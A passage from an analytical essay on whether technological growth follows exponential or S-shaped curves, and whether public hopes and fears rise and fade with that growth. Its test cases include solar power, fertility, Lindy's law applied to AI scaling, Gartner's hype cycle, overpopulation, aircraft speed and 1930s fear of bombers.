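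There are better reasons to expect a plateau this time. China installed about 61 per cent of the new capacity in 2025, and PV Tech explains that developers there rushed to finish projects before auctions replaced fixed tariffs in the middle of the year, then slowed down. PV Tech's *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025* reports that SolarPower Europe, a trade body with an incentive to be optimistic, also expects additions to decline in 2026. But the energy crisis that followed the outbreak of the Iran war has made many governments keener on solar. Even if additions do level off, that would do little to vindicate the earlier projections, because a plateau predicted every year will eventually happen.

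### Fertility and population

The essay also uses United Nations projections of birth rates as an example. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990, a fall of about 0.03 a year. Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) gives the projection for 2100 as 1.8, which would be a fall of only about 0.006 a year, a fifth of the earlier pace.

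The UN has had to lower its population projections. Its projection for 2100 fell from 11.21 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in 2024, according to a study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, described in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. Over about the same decade, ThePrint reports, the UN's estimate of the chance that population will peak this century rose from 30 to 80 per cent. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also found that 37 countries had recently recorded 9.3 per cent fewer births than the UN had projected, according to bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They found a downward trend in 219 of 236 countries and territories, and none of these trends had levelled off.

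Astral Codex Ten says that birth rates in these countries keep falling at a constant rate. Worldwide, however, the decline has slowed. Global fertility was about 5.3 children per woman in 1963 (James, 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*), so it fell by about 0.07 a year up to 1990 and by less than half as much a year afterwards. Fertility can't fall below zero, so the UN was right to expect the decline to slow at some point, but it expected this too early in many countries.

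Population forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the number of people would become infinite in November 2026. Their curve rose faster than an exponential because the percentage growth rate had been rising for centuries. That rate peaked within a few years of their paper.

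Platt's more modest assumption in 1965, that population would go on doubling every 40 years, implies about 9.5 billion people in 2024 and nearly 27 billion in 2084. The UN estimates 8.2 billion for 2024 and expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The exponential was only about 16 per cent too high after nearly 60 years, but the error will be much larger after 120 if the UN is roughly right. Population forecasters extrapolated growth too far in the 1960s, then overcorrected when they projected the fall in birth rates.

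### Whether a model should include the bend

In September 2025, LessWrong users argued about what to do when a trend must bend at an unknown point. The argument began with a post whose author complained about charts, mostly of AI progress, that rise exponentially to the edge of the page. The author held that an exponential is always the wrong long-run model of growth because resources run out. In the author's view, an S-curve at least has the right general shape, and a forecaster who leaves out the bend encourages foolish decisions. The author wanted modellers to guess where growth would end and to give a range if they were unsure.

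Several commenters replied that an S-curve that bends in the wrong place is no better than an exponential. People who draw S-curves tend to put the present near the middle, even though growth may have reached only 1 per cent of its ceiling. The bend then looks informative but comes from noise in the data or the forecaster's choice of formula. One commenter compared exponentials to the rule that a spring's force is proportional to how far it is stretched, which physics teachers use without modelling the point at which the spring breaks. The author answered that refusing to predict the end of growth doesn't protect anyone from it, since an investor who doesn't forecast a crash still loses money in one.

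The two sides were partly talking about forecasts of different lengths. In the example at the start of this section, if the ceiling is 1,000, someone in year 3 can safely use the exponential to forecast year 5, because the error is only 3 per cent. For year 10, the exponential would give about double the true value. But a logistic curve with the ceiling wrongly set at 100 would give less than a fifth of the true value, so predicting a levelling off can easily make the long forecast worse. The tests described earlier don't settle which curve is better, since exponentials held up well for costs but did worse than logistic curves for product performance.

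Forecasters can sensibly compromise by drawing the exponential only as far ahead as they trust it and stating separately what might stop it, as some of the commenters also suggested. One commenter had bet $250 that the length of tasks AI systems can complete would grow more slowly than exponentially. He based the bet on specific obstacles he expected AI developers to meet, not on a fitted sigmoid.

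### The Lindy argument

When nobody understands what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the essay's example, a geyser erupting within the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence if the date on its sign showed that it last erupted 100,000 years ago, but no surprise if it last erupted ten minutes ago.

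The rule follows from the assumption that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Call its age t and its total lifetime T. The fraction of its life that has already passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if T is less than t + s, which means that t/T is greater than t/(t + s). The chance of this is:

1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

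The essay applies this to AI and counts from 2019, when companies are usually said to have begun improving AI mainly by making models larger. With t = 7, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 per cent, and the chance that it ends within seven years is 50 per cent. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same reasoning in 1993. He had seen the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and worked out a 50 per cent chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after he saw it.

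The result depends heavily on the starting date. Astral Codex Ten mentions 2017 as an alternative, which would reduce the chance to 18 per cent. Starting in 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, gives 13 per cent. If a new trend began in 2024, when companies started training models to reason at length, the chance is 50 per cent. The formula can't show which starting date is right, because that depends on what counts as the same trend.

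It also depends on the distribution of lifetimes. The formula describes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving another s years is (t/(t + s))^α, with α = 1. The essay assumes this distribution but admits to not knowing what it would mean for AI. It also describes the law in two ways that don't agree. If seven more years is the median, then α is 1 and the chance of ending within two years is 22 per cent. If seven years is the average, then α must be 2 and the chance is 40 per cent. (With α = 1 the average is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long.)

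Real lifetimes may follow neither version. We know that a 90-year-old is unlikely to live another 90 years because we have seen how long other people live. Under Lindy's law, a trend becomes less likely to end in any given year as it gets older. The opposite seems more plausible for exponential growth towards a ceiling, since each doubling uses up as much room as all the earlier ones combined. The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people mostly ask when a trend will end after it has become famous or begun to look shaky.

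I take the 22 per cent figure as a reminder that trends don't usually end just because someone has started to analyse them. It is less useful for estimating a ceiling, because if a quantity doubles every year and has even odds of continuing for another seven years, it has even odds of growing at least 128-fold.

### Forecasting from known constraints

Astral Codex Ten recommends forecasting from an understanding of the process and using Lindy's law only as a last resort. For example, an engineer could have calculated that ramjets would reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for something faster. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* similarly recommends looking for whatever will eventually stop the growth. In an epidemic, if each patient infects R₀ others at first and people mix at random, new infections should start to fall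 once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, which is two-thirds when R₀ is 3.

Even a rough estimate of the ceiling from outside the data is useful, because raising the ceiling delays the slowdown only a little when growth is exponential. In the example with yearly doubling, raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 delays the inflection point by only 3.3 years. So an engineer who knows a limit to within a factor of ten can often predict when growth will slow to within three or four doublings, which isn't possible from the early data alone.

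Solar power shows how far this can differ from Lindy's law. Solar panels produced a little over 8 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, pv magazine reports, so their output would have to grow about twelvefold to match the world's current electricity use. Output grew by about 27 per cent that year, and at that rate it would grow twelvefold in about ten years. Growth would have to slow by then unless demand for electricity rose enormously. Lindy's law, counting from Hoekstra's starting date of 2002, gives only a 29 per cent chance that the trend will end in that time.

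Processor clock speed is a similar case. In 2004 it had been rising for 33 years, so Lindy's law would have given a 6 per cent chance that the rise would stop within two years. An engineer who knew how little further the voltage could fall would have thought a stop much more likely.

However, forecasters can be wrong about the constraint. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that, because the amount of oil in the ground was finite, American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, but new drilling methods took it past that level in 2018. World production kept growing, and *Sigmoids behaving badly* describes a long series of later forecasts that wrongly predicted an imminent peak. Oil is finite, but the amount worth extracting depends on prices and drilling technology, and both changed.

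## Whether hopes and fears follow the growth curve

A forecaster who knows exactly when a technology will stop improving still needs the second and third premises to predict when people will stop expecting miracles or disasters from it. These premises are that people form their largest hopes and fears by extrapolating current growth, and that those hopes and fears fade when growth slows.

People who expect a technology to end poverty and people who expect it to end civilisation both think it will become extremely powerful, usually because it has improved quickly so far. Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that when Benjamin Franklin watched early hot-air balloons, he saw at once that flight would transform war, and he hoped it would convince rulers of the folly of fighting. A century and a half later, British politicians expected bombers to end European civilisation.

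Mistaken hopes are easier to detect than mistaken fears. If a company promises a product and doesn't deliver it, investors notice within a few years. Someone who warns of a catastrophe could still be right for as long as it hasn't happened.

The public can also remain unafraid during rapid growth, as it did in the decades after 1860. According to Landau-Taylor, the closest thing to a popular apocalyptic fear then was the "coal question", the worry that industry would exhaust its only source of power. The argument extrapolated a rising curve and intellectuals knew it well, but the public took almost no notice, even during debates about high coal prices.

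### Why an exponential always looks about to explode

The best argument for a link between growth and mood comes from a critic of the mood. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay of 2006, the writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that an exponential seems about to shoot up to infinity from every point on it. Suppose someone draws a chart of a quantity N that grows at rate r, and scales it so that today's value touches the top. The height of the curve s years before today, as a share of the whole chart, is:

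N(t − s)/N(t) = e^(−rs)

The right-hand side does not depend on the date t. If the quantity doubles every ten years, its value ten years ago is always half the height of the chart, and its value fifty years ago is always about 3 per cent. A chart drawn in 1900 would therefore have had the same long flat stretch and steep rise at the right-hand edge as one drawn in 2000.

Kelly mainly criticized Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots the gaps between major events against how long ago they happened. Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended it to the present, it showed the singularity happening right then. Kelly thought a chart made by Franklin in 1800 would have shown it happening in 1800, since a chart like this always puts the singularity at the date from which it counts back.

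In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that he had never used "singularity" to mean a point of infinity. His metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which an outside observer finds it hard to see past. This is a fair reply about the word, but it doesn't address Kelly's point about the charts.

Some curves really do explode, however. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains that a mathematical singularity requires a growth rate that goes to infinity, which an exponential never reaches at any finite date. A simple example of a true singularity is growth in proportion to the square of the level:

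dN/dt = aN², which gives N = 1/(a(T − t))

N becomes infinite at the date T, which stays the same no matter when someone calculates it. Von Foerster's population curve of 1960 was close to this type, so it yielded a specific month for doomsday. Kelly's argument doesn't apply to such a curve. We can't tell from the shape of past exponentials whether AI would follow one if it began to improve itself.

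For ordinary exponentials, Kelly's argument supports the second premise. If people judge the future from a chart of the past, they should feel that they live just before the explosion for as long as growth lasts. The argument supports the third premise less well, because the feeling should fade late. In the earlier logistic example, with r = 0.1 and a ceiling of 100, the level rises from 33 to 50 in the seven years before the inflection point. An exponential that reached 50 at the same time would have risen from 25. The logistic chart is a little less steep, but it has curved upwards all the way, and few people would notice the difference by eye.

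The argument also concerns only the shape of the curve, not the level of danger. In comments on a 2026 reissue of the essay, one reader objected that the interesting question had always been whether some new form of organisation would suddenly appear, which can happen while the underlying quantity grows smoothly. Kelly appears to have replied, accepting the point and adding that such a transition could come any day. He had already argued in 2006 that people living through a real transition would find life fairly ordinary. If he is right, public calm is no better than public fear as evidence of whether a transition is under way.

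### The hype cycle and its tests

The hype cycle, which the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995, is the best-known picture of how hope changes over time. A breakthrough or demonstration sets off publicity, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". They then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" as early projects disappoint. Expectations recover slowly as early adopters find real uses, and settle on a plateau when the innovation goes mainstream. Gartner describes the vertical axis as a measure of expectations and says the cycle often takes three to five years, although some innovations drop out on the way.

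Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, adapted the curve from a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick, who had observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a computing department. Fosdick had not measured this, and the writer David Gerard points out that he did not assume technologies would recover from disappointment. Fosdick's graph also had a separate line for usefulness. Gartner's single line seems to represent publicity at the start and practical success at the end, so it is hard to say what data would contradict it.

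*Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examined Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For tidal power, solar cells and a process that turns coal into gas before burning it, the paper compared the charts with counts of news articles and Internet searches. It strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the company to base it on a mathematical model so that analysts could place technologies on the curve by measurement. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) also looked for hype cycles in Gartner's records and found inconsistencies. But it used the same 46 technologies and three test cases, so the two papers amount to one test.

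In 2013, Harro van Lente and two colleagues compared Internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. Attention to each rose and fell, but what happened after the peak differed a good deal. This supports the idea that hype is common, but not that it follows a standard course.

Venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed every annual Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). Of more than 200 technologies, he thought perhaps five had even roughly followed the cycle. He concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). Mullany thinks people believe in the cycle because they remember the technologies that succeeded and unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were.

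Gartner's charts are poor data for this purpose because technologies often vanish between years. Gerard notes that smartphones first appeared in 2006, already past the trough, and were never shown at the peak. Mullany could follow a technology only while Gartner kept listing it.

Free exchange's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, a column in The Economist from August 2024, extended Mullany's work with further data. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into despondency never recover. If both figures are right, about half of breakthrough technologies fall into despondency, because the fifth that reach widespread use this way are the four in ten that recover. Cloud computing, social media and solar power became widespread without a general bust. Carbon nanotubes and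 3D printers for the home went from euphoria to disappointment and have not recovered.

So hype often fades, but the descriptive claim also requires hype to be high during a technology's growth phase and low afterwards. About half of Gartner's technologies never had a clear collapse of expectations, and Gartner's list probably overstates how common hype is, because it covers technologies that have already attracted attention.

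### Hype often comes before growth in use

Timing is a bigger problem for the causal claim. According to Gartner, publicity often begins before there are usable products. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, laid the hype cycle over the usual S-curve of adoption and placed most of the rise and fall in expectations before adoption begins. Their diagram is a conceptual sketch, so it can't show how often this happens. But if it is even roughly right, hype usually collapses shortly before the number of users grows fastest.

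A collapse that early can't be due to slower growth in use. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate has hardly fallen when 1 per cent of the eventual users have adopted a technology. That rate also never rises, so it can't explain why expectations recover from the trough.

Railways are a clear example. Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill were among those who bought British railway shares during the mania of the 1840s. Free exchange explains that after the crash, the companies used the capital they had raised to build much of the network. The dotcom boom ended in 2000, when only about 7 per cent of the world's population used the Internet, compared with roughly three-quarters in 2025. In the United States, however, about half of adults were already online in 2000, which puts the end of the boom close to the inflection point. Most of the companies and investors were American, so the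 US figure may be the fairer one to use, and it fits the causal claim much better.

Shi and Herniman offer another explanation for why hype fades. They distinguish emotional expectations, which are vague and spread quickly, from logical ones, which depend on specific evidence and take longer to form. A new technology has hardly any track record, so emotional expectations dominate. People also tend to take risks when a large gain is unlikely, which makes them favour optimistic expectations. Once prototypes exist, people can compare these expectations with the evidence and drop many of them. On this account, hype ends when people learn more about the technology, which could happen while its growth is still accelerating.

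The theory draws on a study by Floortje Alkemade and Roald Suurs, who analysed several thousand public statements about alternative fuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. Positive statements outnumbered negative ones, and their number followed a hype cycle much more closely than the number of negative statements did. This is weak evidence against the idea that hope and fear rise and fall together, because people who spoke negatively about biofuel usually expected it to disappoint, and hardly anyone saw it as an existential threat.

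### What panics and risk surveys can show about fear

Researchers have mostly studied the milder forms of public fear of technology. In a 2020 paper, *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben described a recurring pattern. A new technology becomes popular with young people, and adults worry that it is changing them. Politicians then ask scientists for answers, but the scientists have no general theory to carry over from earlier technologies, so they start almost from scratch. Before they reach firm conclusions, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

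One of her examples is a 1941 study in which the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. According to the US census, 40 per cent of American households had a radio in 1930 and 83 per cent in 1940. Radio ownership was therefore past its inflection point when Preston published. We can't date a whole panic from one study, but it makes sense that worries about children's habits come late, because many children must first have the habit.

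In Orben's pattern, a panic ends because another replaces it, whether or not the older technology has stopped growing. This could easily apply to existential fear too, since journalists, politicians and the public have limited time for either kind of worry. It is much less clear that her account helps predict whether such fears prove justified. Parents who worried about radio could watch a generation of listeners grow up and see whether the harm they feared had occurred, but people who fear a single catastrophe get no such gradual evidence. Their fear also concerns what a technology can do, rather than how many people use it and for how long, as with radio. A few laboratories or governments could cause a catastrophe with a technology that hardly anyone else uses.

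Paul Slovic's research on perceived risk is closer to existential fear because it included nuclear weapons and nuclear power. From the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on characteristics such as how new they were, how many people they could kill at once, and whether those exposed had any control. *Perception of Risk*, his 1987 summary in *Science*, reported that the ratings fell into two main groups: "dread risk", which combined catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and lack of control, and "unknown risk", which combined newness, invisible effects and delayed harm.

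Dread was by far the better predictor of how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. Only the experts' judgments were closely related to annual deaths.

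These results suggest that only part of a fear should fade with time. Fear that comes from unfamiliarity ought to decline as people get used to a technology. Fear of catastrophe need not, because a bomb that can destroy a city is as catastrophic after fifty years as it was in the first. People also tended to dread hazards whose risks they believed were increasing, which supports the second premise, but this concerned growth in the risk, not in the technology's speed, sales or performance. Slovic's surveys mostly compared different hazards at one time, so they can't show how fear of a single technology changes over decades.

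### Landau-Taylor's account and the fear of overpopulation

Landau-Taylor's account of how apocalyptic fears spread and fade has little to do with growth curves. Intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, usually with reasoning that is sound given its assumptions. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, generally with careful qualifications. Activists, journalists and novelists spread these scenarios and drop the qualifications. The public finally loses interest after twenty or thirty years, through the fatigue described earlier, often without anyone having refuted the original argument.

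On this account, the most careful thinkers are hardly ever proven wrong in public because they spoke only of possibilities and others supplied the dates. The account also allows for fears that never become popular. Landau-Taylor mentions engineered pandemics, electromagnetic pulses and experiments with particle accelerators. He thinks these stayed obscure partly because they didn't fit the story of industry destroying itself and partly because the ablest activists chose other causes. This is plausible, but it would be hard to predict which fears will fit the story.

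He gives no data for his estimate of twenty or thirty years, and his own examples vary more than that. He says the fear of a permanently irradiated planet lasted only a decade or two. The fear that global warming would make the Earth uninhabitable spread in the late 1980s, and he thought many people were still emotionally invested in it in 2021, more than thirty years later.

Overpopulation makes a better test, because demographers have yearly estimates of the growth people feared. Landau-Taylor includes this fear, although population is not a technology, because modern farming, sanitation and medicine made the growth possible. The figures below are rounded United Nations estimates.

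| Year | World population | Percentage growth | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 3.2 billion | 2.3% | about 70 million |
| 1970 | 3.7 billion | 2.1% | about 75 million |
| 1980 | 4.4 billion | 1.8% | about 80 million |
| 1990 | 5.3 billion | 1.7% | about 90 million |
| 2024 | 8.2 billion | 0.9% | about 70 million |

Fear of overpopulation was probably strongest between about 1968 and 1974. The biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in 1968 and sold around two million copies. *The Limits to Growth* followed in 1972, with computer projections in which growing population and industry ran into shortages and pollution. Gallup found that far fewer Americans called population growth a major problem in 1999 than in 1971. Polls on the subject were too infrequent to date the peak exactly.

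The yearly gain kept rising until about 1990, so the fear faded well before the growth phase ended. The percentage growth rate fits the causal claim better, since it peaked in 1963, only five to ten years before the fear did. But then fear follows growth only if people were responding to the percentage rate and took several years to notice that it had started to fall.

The delay is plausible, because demographers needed new censuses and surveys to be sure that birth rates were falling, and news of the decline was spreading by the late 1970s. The fall in the growth rate from 2.3 to 2.1 per cent is less likely to have reassured anyone. By 1980 the rate was still more than three-quarters of its maximum, and the world was adding more people each year than when Ehrlich wrote.

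Landau-Taylor's rule doesn't fit easily either. Twenty to thirty years after *The Population Bomb* is 1988 to 1998, but the fear was declining long before that. Its modern version began earlier, with two successful books published in 1948, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*. Counted from those books, the range is 1968 to 1978, which includes the years when the fear was at its height. As with Lindy's law, the answer depends on the starting date.

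Predictions that did not come true by their stated dates explain the timing better. Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million in that decade, far fewer than that. New varieties had raised India's wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Between 1961 and 2023, world cereal harvests grew by a factor of about 3.5, while population grew by a factor of 2.6.

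The fear therefore depended on the growth of both population and food production, and in the 1970s food production mattered more. People could reasonably worry less even while population was still growing quickly, because harvests were growing faster.

Newer fears may also have drawn attention away from overpopulation. In the 1980s Ehrlich became one of the chief organisers of the campaign about nuclear winter, the idea that smoke from burning cities would block out sunlight and ruin harvests. By the end of the decade environmental activists were turning to global warming. Because all this happened over about twenty years, we can't tell from the overpopulation case whether any single cause was enough by itself.

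### Telling the causes of fading apart

A fear may fade because the technology's growth slows, a predicted date passes, people get used to the technology, safeguards reduce the danger, or a newer fear replaces it. These causes often occur together, but each should leave different evidence.

| Cause | When the fear should fade | Evidence that would favour this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | Soon after growth turns down, in a measure chosen beforehand | Fears of equal age fade at different times, in step with their technologies |
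| Missed dates | Soon after the predicted year | Fears with a date drop suddenly and undated ones do not |
| Familiarity | As people gain experience of the technology | The same people become less afraid after they start using it or living near it |
| Safeguards | After a law, treaty or technical remedy takes effect | The fear returns when the safeguard lapses |
| Displacement | When a newer fear spreads | The old fear revives when the newer one recedes |

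Comparing countries would help test some of these explanations. If familiarity reduces fear, people should lose their fear earlier where a technology spread earlier. The comparison is less useful for testing whether slower growth reduces fear, because a threat to the whole species doesn't depend on how many people in one country own the technology. Slow sales in France would do little to reassure someone there who fears a machine built in California.

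It would also help to measure attention and belief separately. Newspaper counts and Internet searches show how much attention a danger gets, while surveys can measure how likely people think it is. If slower growth has made a catastrophe seem less likely, survey answers should change. People who have merely grown bored or found something else to worry about may stop mentioning the danger but still rate it about as likely as before. Landau-Taylor says people "simply wander away from the subject", which sounds more like a loss of attention than a change in belief.

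Some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new threat reduces concern about older ones. The Covid-19 pandemic provided a natural test of this idea. Darrick Evensen and colleagues questioned the same group of British residents about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the pandemic dominated the news. Their concern had hardly declined, although newspapers were writing much less about the climate. The study covered only one country and a little over a year, but it suggests that a fall in newspaper coverage does not necessarily mean that public concern is fading.

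## Aircraft, spaceflight and nuclear technology as test cases

Aircraft, spacecraft, reactors and nuclear weapons each stopped growing by some measure at least forty years ago, long enough to see what happened to the hopes and fears people attached to them.

### Speed records and airliners

The official airspeed record rose for seventy years. The table shows the record that stood at the end of each year listed.

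| Year | Record (km/h) | Gain over the previous decade | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 204 | | |
| 1923 | 429 | 225 | 110% |
| 1933 | 682 | 253 | 59% |
| 1943 | 755 | 73 | 11% |
| 1953 | 1,215 | 460 | 61% |
| 1963 | 2,681 | 1,466 | 121% |
| 1973 | 3,332 | 651 | 24% |
| 1983 | 3,530 | 198 | 6% |

The decade before 1943 looks slow partly because Germany kept secret a 1941 flight in which a rocket plane reached 1,004 km/h. The speed record grew fastest in the late 1950s, rising by more than 1,100 km/h between 1955 and 1959, so the inflection point lies in those years. In July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71, an American reconnaissance plane, reached 3,530 km/h, and that record still stands.

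This plateau would be higher if it included rocket planes. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber in flight, reached 7,274 km/h with a pilot on board in October 1967. Counting it doubles the ceiling and puts the end of growth nine years earlier. Astral Codex Ten puts the limit of ramjets at about 3,500 km/h, but in 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at 10,870 km/h using a closely related engine. The SR-71's record therefore seems to mark the point where governments stopped paying for faster crewed jets, and it is well below the speed air-breathing engines can reach.

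Airliners levelled off earlier and at a much lower speed. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* counts two doublings of cruising speed between the Wright brothers and the Douglas DC-3, and not quite a third before jets arrived. The Geography of Transport Systems, a reference site, lists the DC-3 of 1935 at 346 km/h, the Boeing 707 of 1958 at 897 km/h and the Boeing 787 of 2012 at 902 km/h. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* gives the 707's cruising speed as 525 knots (972 km/h) and that of today's airliners as 480 to 510 knots. By either set of figures, subsonic airliners have gained almost no speed since 1958.

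### Why passengers never got faster planes

Mark Drela, an aeronautics professor at MIT, names fuel as the main reason airliners have not become faster. Close to the speed of sound, shock waves form around an aircraft and drag rises steeply. Airlines have also moved to engines with large front fans, which save fuel but make extra speed even more expensive. Mental Floss reports that Concorde burned 46.85 pounds of fuel per mile with 100 seats, and that a 787 burns 18.7 pounds with 291 seats. Concorde therefore burned about seven times as much fuel per seat, although some of the difference comes from forty years of progress in engines.

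Noise was the political obstacle. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for six months to learn whether people would get used to them. According to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, the share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 per cent, and the share who felt more than a little annoyed rose from 37 to 56 per cent. The FAA also received more than 5,000 claims for damage. The trial shows that familiarity doesn't always calm people, although it measured annoyance rather than existential fear.

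Extra speed was also becoming less valuable, because each doubling saved less time than the one before. A flight of distance d at speed v takes d/v hours, so doubling the speed saves d/(2v) hours. From New York to London, about 5,500 km, doubling the 170 km/h of a 1920s airliner saves 16 hours, but doubling 900 km/h saves only three. Even if passengers had valued every hour equally and each doubling had cost the same, airlines would eventually have stopped paying for more speed.

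Hopes for supersonic travel were highest between about 1963, when President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner, and 1970. Cegłowski recounts at Idle Words that the 747 has a hump because Boeing expected it to carry passengers only until the supersonic plane was ready, and then to become a freighter. But airliner speeds had stopped rising in 1958. The engineers were extrapolating from military aircraft, whose speed records were still rising in 1965.

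Congress ended the American supersonic airliner programme in 1971. William Shurcliff, a physicist who had written the official account of the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, had led a campaign against sonic booms. Economists doubted that the plane would pay for itself, and atmospheric scientists warned about the ozone layer. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land. Concorde entered service in 1976, but only two state-owned airlines flew it.

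Hope therefore did fade after growth slowed, as the descriptive claim predicts. The causal claim fits less well, because people did not need to see speeds level off to lose hope. Congress lost confidence in one project because of its cost and noise, and cancelling that project helped make the plateau permanent.

Some of the hope has returned. Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, flew a small demonstrator faster than sound in January 2025. On 21 November 2026 it ran the core of its own engine for the first time, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). The company has 130 orders and pre-orders for Overture, an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers. NASA is testing the X-59, whose long nose should turn the sonic boom into a soft thump. It first flew in October 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'avion supersonique silencieux X-59 de la NASA relie l'Alabama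 à la Floride* (2026).

In *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA proposed replacing the ban on supersonic flight over land with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the sonic boom's pressure at the ground. Concorde's boom was about 18 times that limit, according to Popular Science's figure.

Overture would cruise at about 1,770 km/h, slower than Concorde. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October 2026 that it would miss its 2029 target, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). Hope for supersonic travel has revived because quieter designs and friendlier regulators may remove an obstacle, even though the aircraft would be no faster than before.

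### The fear of the bomber

Aviation inspired existential fear a generation before the time of Cegłowski's engineer. On 10 November 1932, Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister then serving as Lord President of the Council, told the man in the street that "the bomber will always get through" (Hansard, 1932). He was speaking in a Commons debate on disarmament, and he ended by warning the young that European civilisation would be wiped out in the next war, by air power more than any other force.

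Baldwin argued largely from speed. He said an air attack was to an army's attack as a motor car was to a coach and four horses, so any town near an enemy aerodrome could be bombed within five minutes of the start of a war. Defenders would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, possibly full of cloud, for planes at 20,000 feet or higher. He concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. He added that air warfare was "still in its infancy" and its potential incalculable. This is clear evidence for the second premise, that people form their largest fears by extrapolating current growth.

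Clement Attlee shared the fear, saying in the same debate that civilisation would be wiped out unless governments restrained air warfare. The following week The Spectator (1932) wrote of civilisation "menaced with destruction from the air", but complained that Baldwin had offered no practical remedy. Winston Churchill made the same complaint in March 1933, according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. He agreed that air power might end either war or civilisation, but wanted Britain to concentrate on air defence.

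It is harder to establish how far ordinary people felt the fear. Airminded's *It’s that quote again — II* (2019), part of a historian's blog on early air power, searched digitised newspapers and found that the British press of the 1930s did not quote Baldwin's phrase widely. Another post on Airminded describes a later parliamentary debate in which both sides accepted the phrase as received wisdom and argued only about its implications. The two findings are compatible, because people may not need to quote a claim often if everyone already believes it.

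Fear of aerial bombing was still strong in 1938. In February an MP asked the Commons to condemn it unanimously, calling it a "reproach to civilisation" (Hansard, 1938). In June, after Japanese planes had bombed Canton 12 times in 14 days, another MP called the bombing of civilians a question of "vital importance to the welfare of civilisation" (quoted in Airminded, *Debating bombing and foreign intervention — III*, 2011).

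The war then tested the prediction. In 1937 British planners expected a sixty-day air offensive to kill 600,000 people. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, partly because radar, which British engineers first demonstrated in 1935, solved much of the search problem on which Baldwin's argument depended. Bombing killed several hundred thousand people each in Germany and Japan, but civilisation survived there too. Landau-Taylor notes in Palladium that Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki took about ten years to exceed their pre-war populations.

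The slowing of aircraft speeds played no part in ending the fear that bombers with ordinary explosives would end civilisation. Hardly anyone still held that fear in the ten years after 1953, when the speed record rose by more than it had in the previous fifty. The causal claim is therefore wrong in this case, and so is half of the descriptive claim, because the fear was low while speeds were growing fastest.

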